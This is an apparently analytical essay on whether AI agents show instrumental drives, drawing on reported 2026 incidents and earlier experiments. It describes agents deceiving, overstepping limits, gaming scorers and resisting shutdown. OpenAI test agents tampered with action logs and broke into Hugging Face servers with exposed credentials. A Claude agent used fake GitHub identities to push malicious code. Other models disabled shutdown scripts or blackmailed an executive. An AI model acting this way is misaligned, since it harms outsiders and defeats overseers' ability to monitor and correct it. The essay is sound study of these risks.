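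METR rates each incident on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The levels range from staying within the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each level, judging how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing and how hard the deception would have been to discover.

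Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. Taken at face value, these come closest to scheming. In five of the 44, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. These figures are stronger evidence of concealment than a captioned screenshot, at least for METR's own tests, where it has the transcripts. Many other incidents have only very brief public descriptions, which METR says makes them harder to grade and interpret. The definition of overreach includes the word "knowingly", so a grader with a two-sentence summary has to assume much of what an investigator would want to establish.

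The list can't show how common such behavior is. METR chose its 18 test incidents as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and the other three come from one OpenAI blog post. Claude models are prominent on the list partly because Anthropic publishes so much about them. They are also awkward subjects for a Claude grader, particularly since seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card.

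METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This is reassuring about the listed incidents, but an agent that did erase its logs would be much less likely to be on the list. METR can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

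## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests, 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real organizations and people. These are the strongest cases on record, partly because investigators had long transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and could sometimes rerun an agent from the middle of an incident with one fact changed.

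In a typical test, an agent was assigned to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a secret piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The agents went wrong when they attacked systems outside the exercise or looked for a way to pass without doing the exercise.

### The message board at OpenAI

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

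METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between July 8 and July 13, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The main message board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded, after hours of work, that its task was impossible.

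Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags for a perfect score, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents spent the next several days trying to get past it.

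One agent with a large budget directed much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents tried to replace the practice programs with easier ones, while others tried to alter the records of their own actions or interfere with the scoring. Several experiments required a volunteer to risk its own chance of passing. For example, an agent could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so it would never see the result. Other agents urged one that still had a very large budget to end its run early for such an experiment. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

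Some agents thought that Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and AI models, might have records showing how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. About 700 agents took part in the attack on the company. OpenAI found that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack slowed early on July 12, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20.

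### What the agents were after

The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive. According to METR, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but both reports describe the attack as a means of passing the test.

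The choice of tasks supports this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar contrast between the grids with and without a locked door. The board comparison is less clean, because agents with difficult tasks also worked longer and had more time to come across the board.

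The agents mistakenly expected the scorer to reject the flag, so they held off submitting it and worked on several ways of changing that outcome. A program following the rule "when you have the flag, submit it" would have finished on the first evening. The agents also dropped approaches that failed. After one volunteer never returned from a risky experiment, others warned the board not to repeat it. The agent that had taken charge hoped that Hugging Face's systems would lead to the practice programs, and it seems to have lost interest when nobody found a connection, although its transcript ends soon afterward. This behavior is strong evidence that the agents adapted and took instrumental steps. There is no good evidence of whether they would have stopped on success, because they never found the general method of cheating they wanted.

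The credentials and servers are clear cases of acquisition. So are the administrator rights that agents obtained over OpenAI's own package store.

The evidence of concealment is almost as strong, but most of it involves attempts to fool an automated scorer rather than people. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents in its transcripts were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and that about 7 percent succeeded on a small scale. Whenever they explained why, they wrote about fooling the scorer. They discussed the deception openly in their written reasoning and showed little interest in hiding that reasoning. The hiding therefore depended on who they thought would be reading and what that reader would look at. The clearest attempts to mislead humans were milder, such as an innocuous description attached to a malicious change in one of Hugging Face's code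 repositories.

Agents often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step, which is a limited kind of resistance. METR describes no agent trying to prevent its own shutdown, and the volunteers did nearly the opposite when they accepted what the board called "permadeath." When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait until the service recovered.

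OpenAI had already taken an earlier message board offline on July 5 and blocked the route that agents had used to take over the package store. Agents in new runs built another board within three days. Neither report suggests that these agents knew people had closed the first board, so the rebuilding looks less like defiance than it would if one person had built both.

Earlier events suggest that the model already had this habit before the test. In May, during training, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate. Some agents received a reward for completing a training task by getting around its limits, so training had selected for some of these methods before the agents on ExploitGym began planning how to use them.

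### What the investigators couldn't check

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from June 26 through July 13, which left out the model's training and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it points out any omission that is important to its conclusions.

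The investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They therefore couldn't run the most useful experiments, such as telling an agent on the board that the scorer would accept any correct flag and seeing whether it still joined the attack.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do most of the reading. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. This matters most for negative findings. Quoted reasoning and altered records show that agents tried to fool the scorer, but the conclusion that they hardly ever thought about hiding from people depends on GPT-5.6 Sol not having missed or omitted examples.

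### False identities on GitHub

A smaller incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) involved more direct deception of people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two practice networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The number of runs is more meaningful than the number of actions, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

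That agent, a copy of Mythos 5, searched the internet for terms from its exercise and found an open-source project on GitHub. The agent apparently thought the project was part of the exercise, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes in the blog post *Incident Report*. The agent submitted malicious code to the project. According to AISI, it then researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code.

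An outsider, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware, SC Media reported. The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and used a second account to post a favorable review of its own code. According to a summary of its reasoning in Willison, the agent waited a few minutes before posting so that the review would seem independent. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification." The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm to anyone.

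This is the clearest concealment from people in any of the cases so far. The agent hid more as people became more suspicious, and its false reviewer was useful only if someone believed the reviewer was real. The agent also adapted, trying several other ways to get its code accepted or executed, including direct messages to real people. It acquired accounts under invented names and, briefly, access to an isolated computer on which a suspicious outsider was testing the code.

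The incident resembles MJ Rathbun's campaign against the matplotlib maintainer, but role-playing is a much weaker explanation here. It doesn't easily explain why a second identity appeared just after a public accusation, or why the agent timed that identity's review to seem independent.

The agent resisted correction when Demir tried to stop its code from spreading, but it did not resist AISI. Staff ended every run within an hour of the security alert, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its isolated test environment or attack the institute's systems.

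AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or whether it thought the maintainers were characters in the exercise. Either way, it used the false identities to get code approved. But if it believed the maintainers were fictional, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knows are real.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real systems in three incidents, and it later found a fourth, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in a partner's test environment had left a connection open.

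Anthropic (2026) assessed the incidents in September:

| Model | What it did | What it seemed to believe | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target | The machine was part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company was real and had agreed to take part | It lost access |
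| Internal research model | Broke into neighboring systems after its target shut down | It was on a replica of the internet | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet was simulated | The session timed out |

When their original approach failed, all four models looked for another. Mythos 5 took the longest chain of instrumental steps. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and when that failed, it found an email service that didn't require one. The models also acquired credentials and data that nobody had given them.

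Anthropic found no resistance to oversight and no attempt to hide evidence. The early Opus 4.6 asked to abort the task after finding that its target was unreachable, but another configuration mistake prevented this. It tried to abort seven more times during the run and continued the attack between attempts.

Anthropic calls the behavior misaligned and attributes it to recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept calling their surroundings a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

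Anthropic was judging its own products, so it had a clear interest in the result, though it published the full Mythos 5 transcript and has arranged for METR to investigate independently. Its finding of no concealment covers only these four incidents. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 never hides what it is doing, since the same model invented a reviewer in AISI's test.

Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. These brief accounts show unauthorized access, but they don't include enough detail about the models' reasoning to apply the other signs.

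### Did the models think it was a simulation?

If an agent really believes that a company is imaginary, its attack results from a factual mistake, like MCAS trying to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from there.

Researchers showed Mythos 5 the results of its own actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. It judged that 79 percent of them came from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly said so only about 1 percent of the time. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but something about the ongoing task kept it from concluding that the systems were real.

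The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from the moment it committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still went ahead with publishing in about 45 percent of reruns, with or without the signs. It stopped only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those reruns it began looking for a simulated place to publish instead.

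These results are strong evidence against an honest mistake, because a mistaken model should have become more careful as it became less sure. But they don't show that Mythos 5 knew the truth all along, and it did respond to certainty. When Anthropic tried to read the model's internal state, it found only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had more doubts than it admitted. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers described the answer as a private note, but the difference was only between 13 and 27 percent.

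Researchers tested Opus 4.7 differently because it had already identified its target as real. Giving it more evidence of this barely changed its behavior. When they added a notice that access was prohibited, the share of reruns in which it accessed the company's system fell from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining access was harmless reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have taken permission into account when someone mentioned it, but it almost never raised the issue itself.

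The internal research model had the most reassuring record, since it stopped by itself on recognizing a real company. Yet when Anthropic reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each further ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions in

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43 percent

of runs. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is right. In another rerun, the researchers gave the model a way to quit without penalty if its environment had failed. It always did so within four steps of finding that its target had shut down.

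The simulation explanation is even weaker for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR quotes one writing, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another agent considered the intrusion unethical and stayed out. At most six agents considered reporting the hacking to a human, and none tried to.

### How much the test conditions explain

Willison found the UK incident "entirely unsurprising," since AISI had connected the agents to the internet and turned off the filters. That setup is a strong reason not to use these incidents to estimate how often agents attack outsiders in ordinary work. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could reduce models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1 percent of its previous level. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident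 as serious as its four.

Ordinary faults created the opportunity, and the agents then worked out what to do with it. Neither a disabled filter nor a configuration mistake gives an agent a reason to attack anyone. An open internet connection explains how Mythos 5 reached a public software repository, but not why it then went looking for a phone number. At Knight Capital, by contrast, a piece of leftover code explained every unwanted trade.

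Impossible tasks explain more of the behavior, because they gave the agents a motive. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. Also, nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But AISI found similar behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Even when the task was impossible, an agent could have reported this and stopped.

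The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, thinks the agents were trying to finish the task and had no broader goal. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its four incidents, and the records of the other two mostly support it. This rules out the possibility that a model was secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The behavior is no less goal-directed, however, because an attack that serves an assigned task is still an instrumental step.

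Anthropic had made a similar argument about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, saying that it was using unwanted means to complete its users' tasks and was not pursuing a hidden goal. In April, the AI news site Transformer replied in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* that researchers had feared exactly this kind of failure for decades; Russell's coffee robot also has no goal except the one it was built for.

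The volunteers on OpenAI's message board fit the think tank's description less well, because an agent that gave up its own run was no longer trying to finish its own task. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose, but others gave up real prospects for what they called the "collective." They were still trying to beat the same test, so their goal was only slightly broader. Their sacrifice may also have been a habit from training in teamwork.

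### Momentum and imitation

Some of the agents may have simply gone along with what was already happening. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in, most of them quickly. One justified continuing by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Others joined with little thought about whether the attack would help them.

An agent can also imitate its own earlier actions. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A model weighing the value of the attack should have stopped about equally often in both cases. Part of what looks like determination may therefore be the model's tendency to continue the text already in its context.

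The possibility of imitation weakens the evidence about the hundreds of agents that joined late more than the evidence about those that designed the methods. Imitation can't explain the agent that first proposed collecting information from the scorer after its own run had ended, because the board had no example to copy. It also can't easily explain why that agent later removed its own device, reasoning that the possible benefit was too small to justify the risk of failing its task. The agent in AISI's test had no other agent to copy when it created the second reviewer.

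These objections don't rule out adaptation, instrumental steps or acquisition in any of the three sets of incidents. They leave evidence of concealment in two, directed mainly at an automated scorer in OpenAI's test and at people in AISI's. The evidence on resistance is harder to interpret. The agents resisted restrictions that kept them from the flag, but none of the investigators report an agent trying to stay in operation. Few of these agents had any reason to expect a shutdown, so the lack of such reports is limited evidence that they wouldn't resist one. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and the agents on OpenAI's board that stopped together on July 12 had not been discussing a shutdown deadline.

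## What the record can and cannot show about instrumental drives

The strength of any inference from the record to instrumental drives depends on how much more likely the record was if capable agents have such drives than if they don't. None of the investigators of the 2026 break-ins reported an agent trying to stay in operation, and the control software of the 1980s and 1990s couldn't have tried. A skeptic might conclude from this that forty years of automation have produced no instrumental drives, while someone more worried might conclude from the hacked servers and the invented reviewer that agents now have them.

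### Forty years of old software

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into arithmetic. Let D be the claim that capable AI agents tend to have instrumental drives. After some evidence comes in, the odds on D are

odds before × (chance of the evidence if D is true / chance of the evidence if D is false).

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally likely whether D is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however much evidence there is.

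Suppose someone gives D a 50 percent probability, which is odds of 1. Over forty years, rocket computers, autopilots and trading programs went wrong without showing an instrumental drive. We would certainly expect this if D is false, but we would also expect it if D is true, because D is about capable agents, and the old software could not represent its own shutdown or compare possible futures. Suppose that, if D is true, there was still a 2 percent chance that this software would have shown some crude form of the drive. The new odds are 1 × 0.98 / 1 = 0.98, which is a probability of 0.98 / 1.98, or 49.5 percent, half a percentage point lower than before.

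The same record is much stronger evidence against the broad version of Omohundro's thesis, which covers anything that is trying to accomplish something. If that version were true, at least a few of the old machines should have shown a drive. If the chance of seeing none was only 10 percent, a 50 percent prior falls to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent. The record is therefore decent evidence against a claim about machinery in general, but that result does not carry over to D.

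The 2 percent stands for a single doubt, about whether software of this kind could have a drive at all, and the answer is the same for every accident. If it couldn't, none of the accidents is evidence for or against D. Their likelihood ratios therefore can't be multiplied as if each accident were an independent test. Doing so for a hundred accidents with a ratio of 0.98 each would give 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 and wrongly bring D down to 12 percent.

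The old cases are no better as evidence for instrumental drives. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary on AI obedience, lists the Flash Crash and military drone simulations among cases of systems "eliminating obstacles—including humans." But the trading programs in the 2010 Flash Crash were not eliminating anything, and the drone example closely resembles Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment, which the Air Force never ran.

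### No cases in how many trials?

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of an event that hasn't yet occurred. If each of *n* independent trials has the same chance *p* of producing the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 trials produce no cases, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent.

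An early count of AI failures shows how easily the rule can mislead. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found malicious intent of some kind in eight. The AI itself could be seen as the malicious party in only two of these. In one, a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players. In the other, bots that edited Wikipedia kept undoing each other's changes. Both conflicts arose from goals that people had given the software, so neither case shows an instrumental drive. With no instrumental drives found in 92 incidents, the rule gives an upper limit of 3.3 percent.

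That limit applies to incidents like those 92, which involved AI systems from 2021 and earlier. It does not cover agents that can plan for days, because the rule assumes that the next trial comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Similarly, no number of Ariane 4 flights without a horizontal bias overflow could put a limit on the risk for Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

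The tests of 2026 at least involve the right kind of system. AISI reported that no model tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems in 122 runs, which puts an upper limit of 2.5 percent on the rate of such attempts. Those runs were spread across seven models, and for Mythos 5 alone, with 43 runs, the limit is 7 percent. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board are closer to a few trials than to 1,200, because most of them ran on the same model and copied one another after reading each other's messages. They therefore don't support the limit of 0.25 percent that 1,200 independent trials would give.

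Investigators can also miss cases. If they would notice only a fraction *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), so noticing only half doubles the limit. Nobody knows *d* for the OpenAI transcripts, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading.

The hardest number to estimate is *n*, the number of runs that test for resistance to shutdown. A run counts only if the agent expects a shutdown, can prevent it and would lose something if it happened. Assuming Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have caught any resistance, it would put the upper limit on the rate of resistance at about six in a billion if every transcript met those conditions, but at 10 percent if only 30 did.

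### How far the 2026 cases move the estimate

The break-ins are strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes take forbidden steps to finish a task, which is a narrower claim than D. Someone who believed that language models merely imitate helpful assistants might have given such incidents a 5 percent chance. If the narrower claim made them 90 percent likely, the likelihood ratio is 18, which raises a 50 percent prior to 95 percent.

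For D the ratio is smaller, because agents with no general drive might have done the same things. The agents had very difficult, sometimes impossible tasks, and their training had rewarded persistence. Suppose the break-ins were 90 percent likely if D is true and 45 percent likely if it is false, a ratio of 2. The lack of reported resistance to shutdown counts slightly against D. Few agents had reason to expect a shutdown, so this lack might be 80 percent likely if D is true and 95 percent likely if it is false, a ratio of 0.84. Combined with the 0.98 from the old record, these ratios give odds of 0.98 × 2 × 0.84 ≈ 1.65, or a probability of 62 percent.

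These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on one of them:

| Chance of the break-ins if D is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of D after all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 1.2 | 50 percent |
| 45 percent | 2 | 62 percent |
| 18 percent | 5 | 80 percent |

The top row fits the view that impossible tasks and training for persistence were enough to produce the break-ins. The cases from everyday use are a modest reason to choose a lower row, because a drive should show up across different assignments, and agents doing quite different jobs took a paid subscription, a mailbox and another agent's account without asking. But many of those cases rest on posts from X, and each agent may have taken these things only to do the job at hand.

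Evidence about self-preservation comes mainly from experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran the shutdown test with math problems, and some models, notably OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown script. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that this behavior disappeared when the prompt clearly put allowing the shutdown ahead of solving the problems, which suggests that conflicting instructions had caused it. Palisade then reported that some newer models still interfered despite explicit instructions. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, also from 2025, models managing a fictional company's email sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had given the models few other options and had placed the compromising information conspicuously close to the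 threat of replacement. Both experiments show what models can do under pressure, but not how often they do it in ordinary work. A model that treats the scenario as fiction may also just be continuing the story in the expected way.

### The ordinary-accident reading

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents, even if everyone involved is competent. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that the parts of these systems interact in complicated ways and are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Operators can't understand events as they happen. Perrow saw no complete cure, because decentralizing an organization loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralizing it does the reverse.

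Other researchers pointed to organizations that run dangerous systems for long periods with very few accidents. These organizations rely on backups, constant training and a culture in which people watch for small signs of trouble. But even good organizations can suffer "practical drift," in which daily practice gradually moves away from the written procedures. Nancy Leveson concluded that correcting the Therac-25's software errors one at a time did not make the machine safe, because the causes of its accidents also lay in how the company managed risk.

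On this view, the Hugging Face attack started with OpenAI's test rather than the agents' own goals. The company gave its agents impossible tasks and a way to communicate, and took nine days to notice the attack. Better isolation and monitoring would have prevented it. Buckley, a commentator quoted by Live Science, warned readers to separate the technical evidence from "the marketing narrative," since AI companies want their models to look powerful. VUB, a university in Brussels, reported a similar complaint from its mathematician Ann Dooms about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the agents' message boards as a succession of "AI civilisations."

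The broadest statement of this outlook is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and organizations adapted, and they expect that people can stay in control of it. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a very speculative risk, and they argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They recommend making society more resilient to prepare for risks that nobody can estimate well.

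The best reply is that safety margins that are ample against chance can provide little protection when one of the interacting parts is searching for a way through. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Suppose there are four layers, and at any moment each has a 10 percent chance of a hole in the relevant place. The chance that all four holes line up is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Now suppose an agent can try 20 independent routes through each layer. It gets through one layer with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, and through all four with probability 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60. Real routes aren't independent, and a good monitor would stop the agent after a few failures, but searching can still make a breach much more likely than it would be by chance.

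The break-ins also expose a gap in the argument that unreliable systems will fail in minor jobs first. The agents did fail early, during testing, and OpenAI's software for customers made such behavior far rarer. But the argument assumes that people decide when a system gets access to anything important. The agents found login credentials that nobody had given them, and they harmed outsiders during the test that was supposed to come before deployment. Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, thinks better planning could have limited the breach, but he also calls it "an inflection point in AI safety," because the models are now powerful enough for a failed evaluation to reach real systems.

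### The threat-model reading

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) set out the threat model as six premises and gave each a probability. The first three are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The other three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways, that this will grow until humanity has lost control entirely, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith chose not to rely on a sudden leap in AI capabilities or on the assumption that agents maximize a utility function.

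Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the overall risk is the product of the probabilities. If the 2026 cases raised the probability of the premise about seeking power from 50 to 75 percent and the other probabilities stayed the same, the overall risk would rise by half. The cases bear much less on the premise that power-seeking will grow until people lose control, because Hugging Face shut the agents out within days.

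People who hold this view expect the danger to come from a machine's indifference to whatever is in its way, not from malice. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that an AI system's instrumental goals are easier to predict than its final ones, just as drivers with different destinations all have to stop for fuel.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to OpenAI's agents in *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026). He listed the mitigating circumstances, including that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards, but thought they missed the point. He also considered the objection that the agents were only following people's instructions, and replied, much as Transformer had about Mythos Preview, that misalignment was always going to work this way.

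Alexander also thinks the incident answers a popular objection to the threat model, that language models have no goals and only predict text. He cites *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast that training models to complete long tasks would give them goals at several levels. These goals would be to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of actions that had worked before, and to gain abilities that make the model more successful in general.

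Only a tendency to gain abilities for general use would be an instrumental drive. The break-ins are strong evidence that agents pursue success at the current task. Alexander reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5 percent of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had somehow rewarded using the calculator. A repeated habit like this can be mistaken for a drive, because a model that keeps using a tool it doesn't need can look as if it is collecting tools.

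The main evidence against this reading in the record is that what the agents acquired was closely tied to the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarized the Hugging Face attack as an offshoot of the agents' efforts to trick the scorer. Acquiring resources for a specific task doesn't imply a drive to acquire them in general. Some agents also volunteered to give up their own runs for the group, sacrificing the continued operation that a drive for self-preservation should protect.

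Defenders can answer that larger tasks need more resources. An agent with a week-long task needs access for a week, and one running a company needs much more. The question is then whether acquisition keeps growing with the size of the task or levels off once the agent has enough. The 2026 cases can't settle this, because the tasks were all exercises of roughly the same kind. Alexander himself leaves open whether the agents would have resisted being turned off. He also repeats the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these did, and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is evading human control.

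### The undecided reading, three years later

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reviewed the literature, built a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who work on the risk, but no skeptics. She found strong evidence of specification gaming. The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behavior during training but different behavior later. In one demonstration, an agent trained only on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Hadshar found the conceptual arguments for power-seeking strong but knew of no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. She called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive."

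Hadshar wrote that one plausible explanation for the missing examples was that the models of the time were not yet capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. A skeptic would answer that AI systems don't tend to seek it. In 2023 both explanations fitted the evidence equally well, as with the old control software. But they implied different outcomes as systems improved, and systems have since improved greatly. Unauthorized acquisition has appeared in capable agents, which favors Hadshar's explanation, though how much depends on the same judgments as in the table.

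Hadshar found no public examples of power-seeking, but whether that still holds depends on the definition. She used Carlsmith's, under which power-seeking means active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways the designers didn't intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. OpenAI's agents took over servers, obtained administrator rights and rebuilt their message board after losing it. Nobody intended this, so it was arguably power-seeking. It is less clear that problems with their objectives caused it, because the agents were trying to pass a test, as OpenAI wanted, and the problem was the means they used.

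Goal misgeneralization could explain that willingness. If every training task had a solution, an agent that learned to complete the task would behave the same as one that learned never to stop trying. On an impossible task, the first might report failure, while the second would keep looking for something to attack. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because the investigators couldn't examine the training of OpenAI's main model.

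An undecided view has its own weakness, because "we can't rule it out" applies to many alarming claims. One of the researchers Hadshar interviewed had heard this objection from intelligent critics, who said that if they accepted such speculative evidence about AI, they would also have to believe many other people with strange warnings. Her answer, in effect, was that a catastrophe this large deserves serious concern even if nobody can say how likely it is. That argument is a reason to take precautions, but it gives no reason to think the drives exist. The undecided view is more useful if its holders state in advance what would change their minds. A clear candidate is an agent that, across several unrelated tasks, gathers access it has no current use for or blocks a shutdown after its work is finished.

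### From forbidden means to a general drive

The record shows agents taking power for one purpose. The threat model's claim of a drive also requires a reason why agents with many different purposes would take power. The best-known attempt to provide one is a set of theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies an idealized agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each and always follows the best possible policy. It defines the power of a state as how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

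Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single shutdown state gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3, and one with *k* states to choose from gets *k*/(*k* + 1). So even before we know which states have the highest rewards, we can expect an agent to get more reward when it has more states to choose from.

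The argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown relies on counting. Suppose an agent cares about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, being switched off is best only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this that doesn't depend on how likely the different rewards are. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay gives an assignment that favors staying on. So among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, at least as many favor avoiding shutdown as favor accepting it.

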